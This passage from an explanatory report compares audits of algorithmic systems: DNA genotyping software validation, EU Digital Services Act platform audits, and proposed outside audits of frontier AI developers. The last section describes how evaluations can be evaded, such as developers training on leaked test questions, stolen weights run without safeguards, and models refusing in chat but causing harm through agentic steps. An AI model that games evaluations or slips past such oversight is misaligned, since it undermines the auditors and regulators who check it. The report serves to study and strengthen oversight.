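If only the suspect and one other person could have left it, the same ratio gives a probability of 99.9%.

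The ratio also gives no information about how or when the DNA got there. Someone may have picked it up in a handshake and passed it on to the gun. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) add that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the number depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. Laboratories can still test the software by mixing DNA from known people. A ratio that favours someone who did not contribute is a false positive, and one that counts against someone who did is a false negative.

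### The standard and the five audits

A laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases. This "internal validation" is a form of internal audit. The *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board, sets out what the validation must include.

Laboratories must "address" four properties: accuracy (whether the calculation is right), sensitivity (whether the likelihood ratio supports true contributors), specificity (whether it counts against non-contributors) and precision (how much the ratio varies when the analyst runs the same data again). They must use samples that represent their casework, including poor-quality ones, and evaluate the inputs that analysts choose. They must also "consider" what happens when an analyst overestimates or underestimates the number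 of contributors. The standard sets no minimum number of samples, and the laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the evidence that it has complied.

Jin and colleagues took their five reports from the only central public repository they knew of. All five concern STRmix. Its developers counted 91 American laboratories as users in March 2025, so most STRmix audits are not in the repository. Two of the reports came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. The reports date from 2016 to 2024 and total more than 280 pages.

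Jin extracted every relevant requirement containing the word "shall". Where the wording was ambiguous, the team chose the most lenient reading, so "sufficient studies" could mean a test with two samples. She then searched each report for passages that satisfied the requirements and found that all five audits could count as compliant.

The team next coded the standard and its official factsheet to work out what the writers wanted audits to achieve at each of five stages from Ojewale and colleagues' framework: scope, criteria, testing, judgment and communication. They then coded the reports for practices that fell short of those aims, and went back to the standard to find the wording that allowed those practices.

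### What the audits left untested

| What the standard requires | What at least one laboratory did | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate analysts' inputs | Changed an input and noted whether the ratio rose or fell | How often an analyst's wrong input leads to a wrong result |
| Address precision | Tested one four-person sample | How much the ratio varies for other mixtures |
| Address accuracy | Tested only single-person samples | Whether the calculation is right for simple two-person mixtures |
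| Use samples that represent casework | Described its mixtures as having "varying amounts of allele sharing" | How the software copes with relatives, who share more alleles |
| Demonstrate potential limitations | Advised analysts to be cautious | Which samples the laboratory should refuse |

The most serious gap concerns the number of contributors. In New York's 2021 audit, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some false negatives followed. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the correct number when they measured sensitivity and specificity, although no analyst knows that number in a real case. They tested the effect of analysts' inputs separately, without measuring errors. These tests satisfied both requirements but did not measure how often the analyst and the software together get the wrong answer.

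The number of samples also varied widely. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure sensitivity and specificity, while New York used 40 in 2021. Neither explained why its number was sufficient. The difference matters even if every test goes well. If a laboratory sees no failures in a set of independent mixtures, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

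With 17 mixtures = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%

With 40 mixtures = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

Maryland's laboratory found false positive rates as high as 1.3% in some tests and false negative rates as high as 16%. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated what rate would have been too high. In 2016, New York's laboratory described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

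None of the laboratories used the failures to define which kinds of sample the software should not handle. Some decided to report ratios within a certain range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This protects people from weak false positives, but a false positive above that range could still reach a jury.

That criticism may be a little harsh, because the standard also requires laboratories to base their interpretation protocols on the validation. A laboratory may have put its limits in a manual that Jin and colleagues did not examine. Their sample is also small, and the reports resemble one another partly because laboratories used a template from STRmix's developers. Two of the five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

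At least one laboratory has read the standard more strictly than Jin did, and an accreditor might too. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the state police laboratory in Austin listed provisions on documentation and conformance as unmet for about 18 months, until May 2025. The study therefore shows what the standard's wording permits, but it doesn't show how most laboratories interpret it.

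### How "compliant" gains weight in court

Jin and colleagues connect these gaps to audit washing. Words such as "address", "consider" and "sufficient" allow both a demanding test and a trivial one. The laboratory chooses which to run and approves its own compliance. It has reasons to prefer the trivial test, which takes less work and produces fewer unfavourable results that a defence lawyer could quote. The court may then hear only that the laboratory complied with the standard.

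The study provides good evidence that the standard's wording is loose, but weaker evidence that laboratories exploited it. It describes test samples chosen for convenience but doesn't examine anyone's motives. Three of the five audits were finished before the standard came out, so those laboratories can't have been looking for loopholes in it. More likely, the standard allowed what they were already doing. One Texas laboratory declared in an *OSAC Registry Compliance Form* that its existing validation met every requirement and that it therefore needed no more. This may well be true, but adopting the standard did not lead the laboratory to test anything new.

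In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the state police laboratory had found DNA from several people on a gun and could not say with scientific certainty that Anderson's matched. A federal court found that the genotyping software complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and held that this "weighs in favor of admissibility". Compliance alone did not decide admissibility, because courts also consider testing, peer review, error rates and general acceptance.

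Developers also use the standard and the rulings to promote their products. Cybergenetics (2023), which makes STRmix's main rival, TrueAllele, published its own account of how the program conforms to ASB 018. Its press release *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026) presents the company's record in court as a foundation for the software's reliability. STRmix also publicises a California appeal court's decision to uphold its use in a murder case. These rulings are some evidence of reliability, but a program that works well on three-person mixtures may not work on six-person mixtures.

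### A challenge that succeeded

That was the issue in *United States v. Ortiz*, decided in June 2024. San Diego police had found a handgun in a car with four people in it. The police laboratory's analyst judged that five people's DNA was on the gun, and STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 542,000,000 for Francisco Ortiz. The laboratory had validated the software for up to five contributors and refused samples with more. Ortiz's lawyers argued that the sample probably came from at least six people. They did not dispute that the software worked for samples within the five-person limit.

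Judge Gonzalo Curiel agreed that this was likely. At several places on the genome, the defence expert counted 12 alleles, which would require at least six people, although the analyst dismissed two as artefacts. The sample was smaller than recommended, so some alleles had probably gone undetected. Two of the people in the car were a mother and daughter, who would share alleles and make the number of contributors look smaller, but nobody had told the analyst about them.

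The research also gave reason to doubt the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. In a study of mixtures from 31 laboratories, analysts misjudged that number in 64% of five-person samples and in every six-person sample. In the San Diego laboratory's validation, its analyst misjudged it in 45% of the five-person mixtures.

The government replied that a wrong number of contributors would not matter much. In the laboratory's tests, underestimating the number had produced some false positives, but none with a ratio above 539, far below 542,000,000. But those tests used five-person mixtures, and nobody had shown that six-person mixtures behave the same way. The judge added that the laboratory would have had no reason to refuse six-person samples if the number didn't matter. He excluded the evidence, but that does not mean Ortiz's DNA was absent from the gun.

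Krane was the defence expert, so the case and the 2026 study are not independent. *Ortiz* still shows why Jin and colleagues want audits to include the analyst. The laboratory had set the kind of limit they recommend, but applying it depended on an estimate that its staff often got wrong.

### The case for flexibility

The standard's writers heard many of these objections before publication. Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard* reports that their consensus process takes input from forensic scientists, lawyers, academics and manufacturers. One commenter warned that laboratories could meet the standard with "wholly inadequate" studies. The AAFS Standards Board replied that it could not act because the comment contained no specifics.

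The AAFS Standards Board refused to require tests with set degrees of allele sharing, calling further detail "overly proscriptive", but it did add a requirement to evaluate different hypotheses, partly to cover relatives. It declined to make laboratories compare programs, because they would have to acquire more than one. It also declined to require that the defence be given source code, because that could infringe the developer's rights. In a second round of comments, the board again refused to make the standard retroactive, but agreed that laboratories "shall", rather than "should", consider errors in the number of contributors.

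The board's best argument against a fixed minimum number of samples is that a laboratory might test only a few four-person mixtures before deciding not to interpret them at all, so a minimum would waste its time. But the same commenter had also suggested that the standard specify how a laboratory must decide whether it has enough samples, and the published version doesn't do this either. The board also marked as accepted a proposal that someone independent of the developer and the laboratory should repeat the developer's tests, but the final text doesn't require this.

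Several laboratories told NIST that accreditors had already reviewed their validation studies, and invited its team to inspect the studies privately. Butler and colleagues declined because private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. They consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but found the public validation data too limited for outsiders to assess the method's reliability.

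### Tighter wording or outside testing?

Tighter wording would easily fix many of the problems. A revised standard could require each laboratory to state, before testing begins, which samples it intends to analyse and what error rates it would accept. It could also require analysts to estimate the number of contributors in the main tests, and the report to list the samples on which the software failed. None of these changes needs a universal threshold, which NIST's AI framework also avoids. Jin and colleagues recommend naming who must do each task and involving defence lawyers in writing the standard. SWGDAM, a working group that issues guidance to DNA laboratories, has drafted minimum requirements in its *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*.

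But the laboratory would still choose the samples, set the acceptable error rate and approve the result. Someone else could test the analyst and the software together by preparing difficult mixtures and sending them to the laboratory without revealing how many people contributed. Laboratories already take outside proficiency tests, but Butler and colleagues found that these mostly use DNA from one person, or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

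Comparing programs would reveal another problem, which is that they can give very different results in the same case. In one disputed case, Cybergenetics reports that TrueAllele gave a ratio of around one millionth and STRmix one near a tenth. Both favoured the suspect, but TrueAllele's result was about 100,000 times stronger. Cybergenetics blames the limited data that the laboratory entered into STRmix, though it has an interest in that explanation. The comparison can't establish which program was right, because no sample has a true ratio, but a jury ought to know how much the result can depend on the choice of program.

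Defence access is useful even with a better standard, because a trial concerns one sample and an audit covers only a laboratory's general performance. Butler and colleagues say an expert needs validation data from samples about as complex as the one in the case. Ortiz's lawyers won with such data, without challenging the program's code. Source code matters more for finding programming errors, which a small set of test mixtures could miss. Publishing the validation data would probably help more defendants than releasing the code, since few can afford an expert to read code, and it would reveal fewer of the developer's secrets.

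### What applies to other AI audits

Audit rules in other fields can easily have the same problems of wording. New York's hiring law leaves employers to decide whether software "substantially" assists them, much as ASB 018 leaves laboratories to decide what is "sufficient". Anyone drafting an audit standard could work out, as Jin did, the least that a company could do to satisfy each sentence. Auditors of hiring or medical software could also make the mistake of testing the software and its user separately.

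Other parts of the lesson depend on features of forensic work. A laboratory can mix DNA from five known people and check the answer, whereas an employer can't create applicants whose future performance it already knows. A defendant also has a lawyer with a strong reason to find fault with the audit and a judge who can demand answers and exclude the evidence, while a rejected job applicant usually has neither.

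Even a court's power is limited. The ruling in *Ortiz* kept one result from one jury. The court did not order the laboratory to retest its analysts or review earlier cases in which they had counted five contributors.

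## The EU Digital Services Act: audits modelled on accountancy

Unlike the DNA laboratories, which approved their own compliance, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, including duties concerning the algorithms that choose what people see. This extends an arrangement from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant must examine the accounts of any company that sells shares to the public and sign an opinion on them.

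### What accountants mean by assurance

An accountant who audits a company checks its accounts against published rules rather than looking for everything that might be wrong with the company. She gathers evidence and gives one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion means the accounts follow the rules in every important respect, and a qualified one means they do so with a stated exception. An adverse opinion means readers should not rely on the accounts. If she cannot get enough evidence to judge, she issues a disclaimer of opinion and explains why.

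Accountants examine subjects other than company accounts in a similar way, under an international standard called ISAE 3000. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), these accountants collect evidence by inspecting documents, watching procedures, questioning people, asking third parties for confirmation and repeating some procedures themselves.

An opinion also comes with a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor needs high but not absolute confidence, and she states positively that the company complied. For limited assurance, she does less work and concludes only that she noticed nothing to suggest that the company didn't comply. Audits under the Digital Services Act must provide reasonable assurance.

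To decide how much testing this takes, auditors consider three risks, which textbooks often multiply:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose a platform has to tell anyone who reports an illegal post what it decided. The auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that staff would neglect this if left alone (inherent risk) and a 50% chance that the platform's controls would miss the problem (control risk). If she accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing the platform, her own tests may miss the problem at most a quarter of the time:

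Detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.25

If the controls were useless, the figure would fall to 0.125 and she would have to test more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, requires auditors to consider the same three risks. The percentages are guesses, but the approach makes sense when the auditor can recognise a violation. A late reply is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to say when a platform has given too little attention to a risk to elections.

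### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Khoa Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt financial auditing to algorithms. (A different Lam ran the advertising experiment.) In their "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The criteria must be public and precise enough for a clear answer, the auditors need training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be published.

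The auditor first learns how the system works. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes whether the system met each criterion and certifies whether it passed.

Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment for New York's hiring law, which requires only impact ratios. Under these criteria, the company must have someone who is accountable for bias and has enough influence to change the product. It must also have considered how people use the tool. For example, if recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio reflects this.

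The auditor mostly checks tests that the company has already run. Lam and colleagues argue that this is efficient and that the auditor can judge the tests more impartially if she didn't run them herself. They concede that having the auditor test the system directly may guard better against rubber-stamping.

An open-ended investigation has no such list of criteria. Buolamwini and Gebru chose what to test in face analysis software, and found a problem that no standard had required the companies to look for. A criterion auditor in New York would have no reason to examine how a hiring tool treats people over 50, because the law does not mention age. But she can give regulators and customers a definite answer, and another auditor should be able to reach the same one. Lam and colleagues, who all work for BABL AI, a company that sells criterion audits, acknowledge that the method depends on good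 rules.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms and ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026.

Many of the duties the auditor has to check are fairly specific. Platforms must respond to reports of illegal content, explain the main factors in their recommender systems and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. Others are much broader. Each year platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and children, and take reasonable measures against them.

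The platform chooses the auditor. Under Article 37, the auditor must not have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must not influence the auditor's methods, and has to provide documents, staff, data and access to its algorithms and test environments. This is far more access than TalentClue gave the auditors in Barcelona.

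The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and also gives an overall opinion. Unless that opinion is positive, the auditor recommends improvements. The platform has a month to report what it will do, and if it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe an alternative. It sends the documents to the Commission and, about three months after the audit, publishes them without confidential details. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

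So the platform has to answer the auditor in writing, with a regulator reading the reply. New York employers have no comparable duty.

### Two rounds of results

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the next one:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
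|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

An earlier Compact article, *From regulation to reality*, counted 18 negative reports in the first round, whereas 84% of 19 reports is 16. Some reports were probably classified differently in the two counts.

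Most services failed overall even though only 6% of the conclusions were negative, because a service has many duties and failing one is usually enough. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94^50) of failing at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how serious the failures were. In 2025 services most often failed to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal, and 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative.

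Comparing platforms is also risky. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024, but in 2025 it had a higher share of them than any other service. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the act, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

The apparent improvement between the rounds is also hard to interpret, because the percentages for single duties exclude those that auditors declined to judge. If an auditor reaches 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative, and the next year declines to judge five of those 11 duties, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95), even if the platform has changed nothing. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, presents the trend as steady improvement. Some of it probably is, but readers can't tell how much from the averages alone.

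### The duties that auditors declined to judge

In Facebook's first audit, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main ones on systemic risk, manipulative design and the protection of children. KPMG did the same for six provisions in TikTok's audit. The Commission was investigating both platforms, and the auditors argued that it might hold important evidence they had not seen. An industry group to which the large firms belong had recommended this approach.

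Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for auditors to withhold an opinion because the Commission is investigating a platform. Article 37 tells auditors to explain anything they could not audit, so its drafters expected some gaps. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, and an auditor can give an opinion on the available evidence while warning that more may exist. FTI Consulting did this for X, which was also under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the other firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

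In 2025, auditors again reached no conclusion on whether about one in six services had taken adequate measures against systemic risks. KPMG attributes these gaps to the investigations. The public therefore learns the least from an audit when the regulator already has serious doubts about a platform.

### The platform's own definitions

Even where auditors reached a conclusion, they often relied on the platform's interpretation of the law. Holznagel found that EY's criteria for Facebook mostly repeated the text of the act and added Facebook's definitions. Facebook, for instance, defined "timely" complaint handling as handling within 72 hours. EY's contract ruled out legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

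The Commission's rules partly encourage this, since auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has doubts about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". SMACTR's auditors also rely on the company's own standards, but DSA auditors have to assess compliance with a law, and Holznagel argues that they must therefore decide what it means.

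Solarova and colleagues read the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors had treated the same duties very differently. Platforms must not show a user advertisements based on profiling if they are reasonably certain that the user is a child. For Facebook and Instagram, the age that users had stated counted as reasonable certainty. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its method of telling children from adults, but gave no error rate. On recommender systems, KPMG admitted that it could not verify whether TikTok's user controls had worked throughout the year, and TikTok got a negative conclusion. The other platforms passed with evidence that seems no stronger, so an auditor who admits such limits may make the client look worse.

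Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But in its YouTube report, EY explicitly declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. It did compare documents and code with YouTube's public description of its recommender system. This comparison can show whether the description is accurate, but not whether the system recommends harmful videos to teenagers.

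Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. An auditor could create accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and record what the platform shows them. Such tests can catch false explanations. In earlier research they cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos seen by accounts that had never commented on anything. Simulated users can't show how real teenagers react, and the results may depend on small choices such as session length, but these tests would still provide better evidence than a document review.

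Better criteria may also help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Some services had not published their third-round reports by December 1, 2026, but FTI's audit of Pornhub was available. It failed the site on protecting children for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument, so at least one auditor was willing to overrule its client on substance.

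### X changes its auditor

FTI's first audit of X was also unusually critical. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. X treated this purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy created risks.

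X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It said the law was uncertain and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert points out that of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

A company may have good reasons to switch audit firms, and the act does not require it to keep the same one. X's motive is unknown. But the switch replaced a negative conclusion with no conclusion, without X having to show that it had fixed the problem. Although none of BDO's conclusions on single duties was negative, it still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram.

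### Did the audits lead to enforcement?

Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the act by December 2026. AliExpress accounts for €550 million and X for €120 million, which leaves €200 million for Temu.

Little evidence suggests that an audit prompted any of these cases. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before the first audit reports existed, and its fine two years later concerned transparency, not the risk assessments that FTI had criticised. AliExpress was already under investigation when its auditor first reported, so the auditor gave no opinion on systemic risk. Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025. KPMG links the 15 investigations opened by then to companies' answers to the Commission's own requests for information.

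The Commission has also acted on issues where auditors held back. In July 2026 it found that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram broke the act, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The finding appears to be preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. Auditors can judge such features too, as one did in 2025 when it failed a platform partly for its infinite scrolling.

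Officials may have used audit reports as background, and their files are not public. Under the Commission's rules, audits are one source among several, so independent investigations do not mean the system has failed. Audits may also lead companies to fix problems before anyone fines them. In one year, the share of negative audit conclusions on recommender systems fell to zero from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty. But these duties mainly require companies to explain the system and offer choices, which they can do without making their recommendations safer.

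### Ritual and the paying client

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power warned that checking can become a ritual. Auditors cannot watch everything a large organisation does, so they check its controls, and the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to check. The audit reassures outsiders whether or not the underlying work has improved. Power also described a "regress of mistrust", in which outsiders who stop trusting the organisation's controls have to trust the auditors instead, and then someone has to check the auditors.

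Much of the evidence on systemic risk fits his description. In at least three of the first audits, the auditors recommended clearer procedures for deciding when a new feature needs a risk assessment. Albert notes that they did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

An audit is more likely to become a ritual when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor. An auditor with stricter standards than the law requires may lose business.

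Defenders of the model can point to three safeguards. An auditor who approves a bad platform risks lawsuits, penalties and damage to her reputation. Albert mentions that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million over faked audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. The ten-year limit prevents a firm from keeping a client forever. And the Commission sees the report and can investigate for itself, so a lenient opinion doesn't protect a platform from a fine.

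More than 80% of the services received a negative opinion from auditors they paid, which also counts against the idea that companies simply capture their auditors. But the safeguards work unevenly. Fear of liability seems to have led auditors to say less about the most disputed duties. The ten-year limit on keeping the same auditor is long, and it doesn't stop a company from dismissing a critical one. The Commission is the strongest safeguard, but it has not formally objected when auditors skipped the duties it is investigating.

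Having the Commission choose the auditors would remove most of their incentive to please the platforms, even if the platforms still paid them. The criteria would remain vague, however, and auditors would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable measure against a risk to elections. The Commission could address this by publishing more guidelines like those on children and requiring new auditors to follow up their predecessors' negative findings. On December 4, 2026, it began collecting evidence for a review of the act.

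### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires less outside checking. Providers must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, but most can do this themselves. They check their quality management, technical documentation and development process against the act, then sign a declaration that the system complies. A notified body must examine some biometric systems, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. National authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines. The main high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, so even the self-assessments are not yet compulsory. Once they are, an agency like Barcelona Activa will be able to ask for its recruitment vendor's declaration, but the vendor will not need an independent auditor's opinion to support it.

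## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Most sellers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will be able to certify their own compliance, but Illinois will require the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Until then, outsiders mostly need an invitation from the developer to examine more than the public product.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how outside audits of frontier AI developers should work. It counts a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier developer trains or substantially extends such a model. The proposal does not cover deployers, such as an employer that only uses the model to rank CVs.

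The proposal has more than 40 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and might carry out these audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.

### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. For each risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

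An auditor who tests a single model could get an accurate result and still misjudge the company, for several reasons:

- The auditor examines the well-known chatbot, but the riskiest model is one that only the company's staff use.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the results no longer describe the product.
- Each part passes its test, but the combination is dangerous. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it take many small steps.
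- The public product is well protected, but a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it without the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, and they resemble the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described for fairness. To avoid these errors, the auditor would also look at computing hardware and governance. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned, and an auditor can learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a safety check.

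### Why outputs alone are not enough

An auditor with black-box access can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. Cen and Alur accept this as a minimum, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more. One difficulty is that testers easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, and an auditor tries 1,000 of them:

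Chance of seeing no failure = (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

If the public then makes ten million such requests, the model will fail about 1,000 times.

With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations and use them to search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. This matters if someone might steal the model, because a thief could retrain it too. With "grey-box" access, which is partial, the auditor might see, for example, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

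A model's weights would not show an auditor who overruled the safety team. To find that out, she needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, data and other information about how the company built and tested the system. The 2026 proposal, which Casper co-wrote, adds interviews, incident reports and records of decisions.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and only a few, mainly government institutes, had tried anything deeper.

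### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state a level of assurance, as accountants do, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their own rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box tests of several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
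| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
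| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might confirm that she repeated the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure. The highest level borrows from arms control, since the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

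Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so for now auditors have to assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

An audit can also go out of date within days. The proposal therefore combines yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when they change.

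### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give auditors access. A copy of the weights could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government, and at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law may restrict access to training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

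Before a merger, companies often let a separate "clean team" study confidential files without taking part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI audits could use similar safeguards, with auditors working on the developer's premises, using monitored computers, signing confidentiality agreements and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. Software can also let an auditor run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

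Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without permission.

Strict security can make an audit harder to check. The proposal calls for enough documentation for another auditor to repeat the main steps, but the auditor may be unable to produce it if the developer bans copying and note-taking. It would be better to let the auditor keep full notes on the developer's premises, where an oversight body could inspect them.

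### Independence and the report

Developers would still usually choose and pay their auditors, as large platforms do under the Digital Services Act. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties, and the lead auditor owns no shares directly in the company.
- Standard contract terms prevent a company from shopping for an auditor who will accept less access or a narrower report.
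- People wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction.
- The fee does not depend on the result, and at AAL-3 it comes from someone other than the developer.

These rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited five frontier developers and did nothing else would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. Many experts also own shares in the companies where they used to work. The proposal would let them take part in limited roles if they disclosed their shares.

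The audit report would state the scope, anything left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. The board and relevant executives would see the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

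### Illinois, California and New York

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of these companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The other two laws are California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Earlier drafts of the New York law also required audits, but legislators dropped the requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

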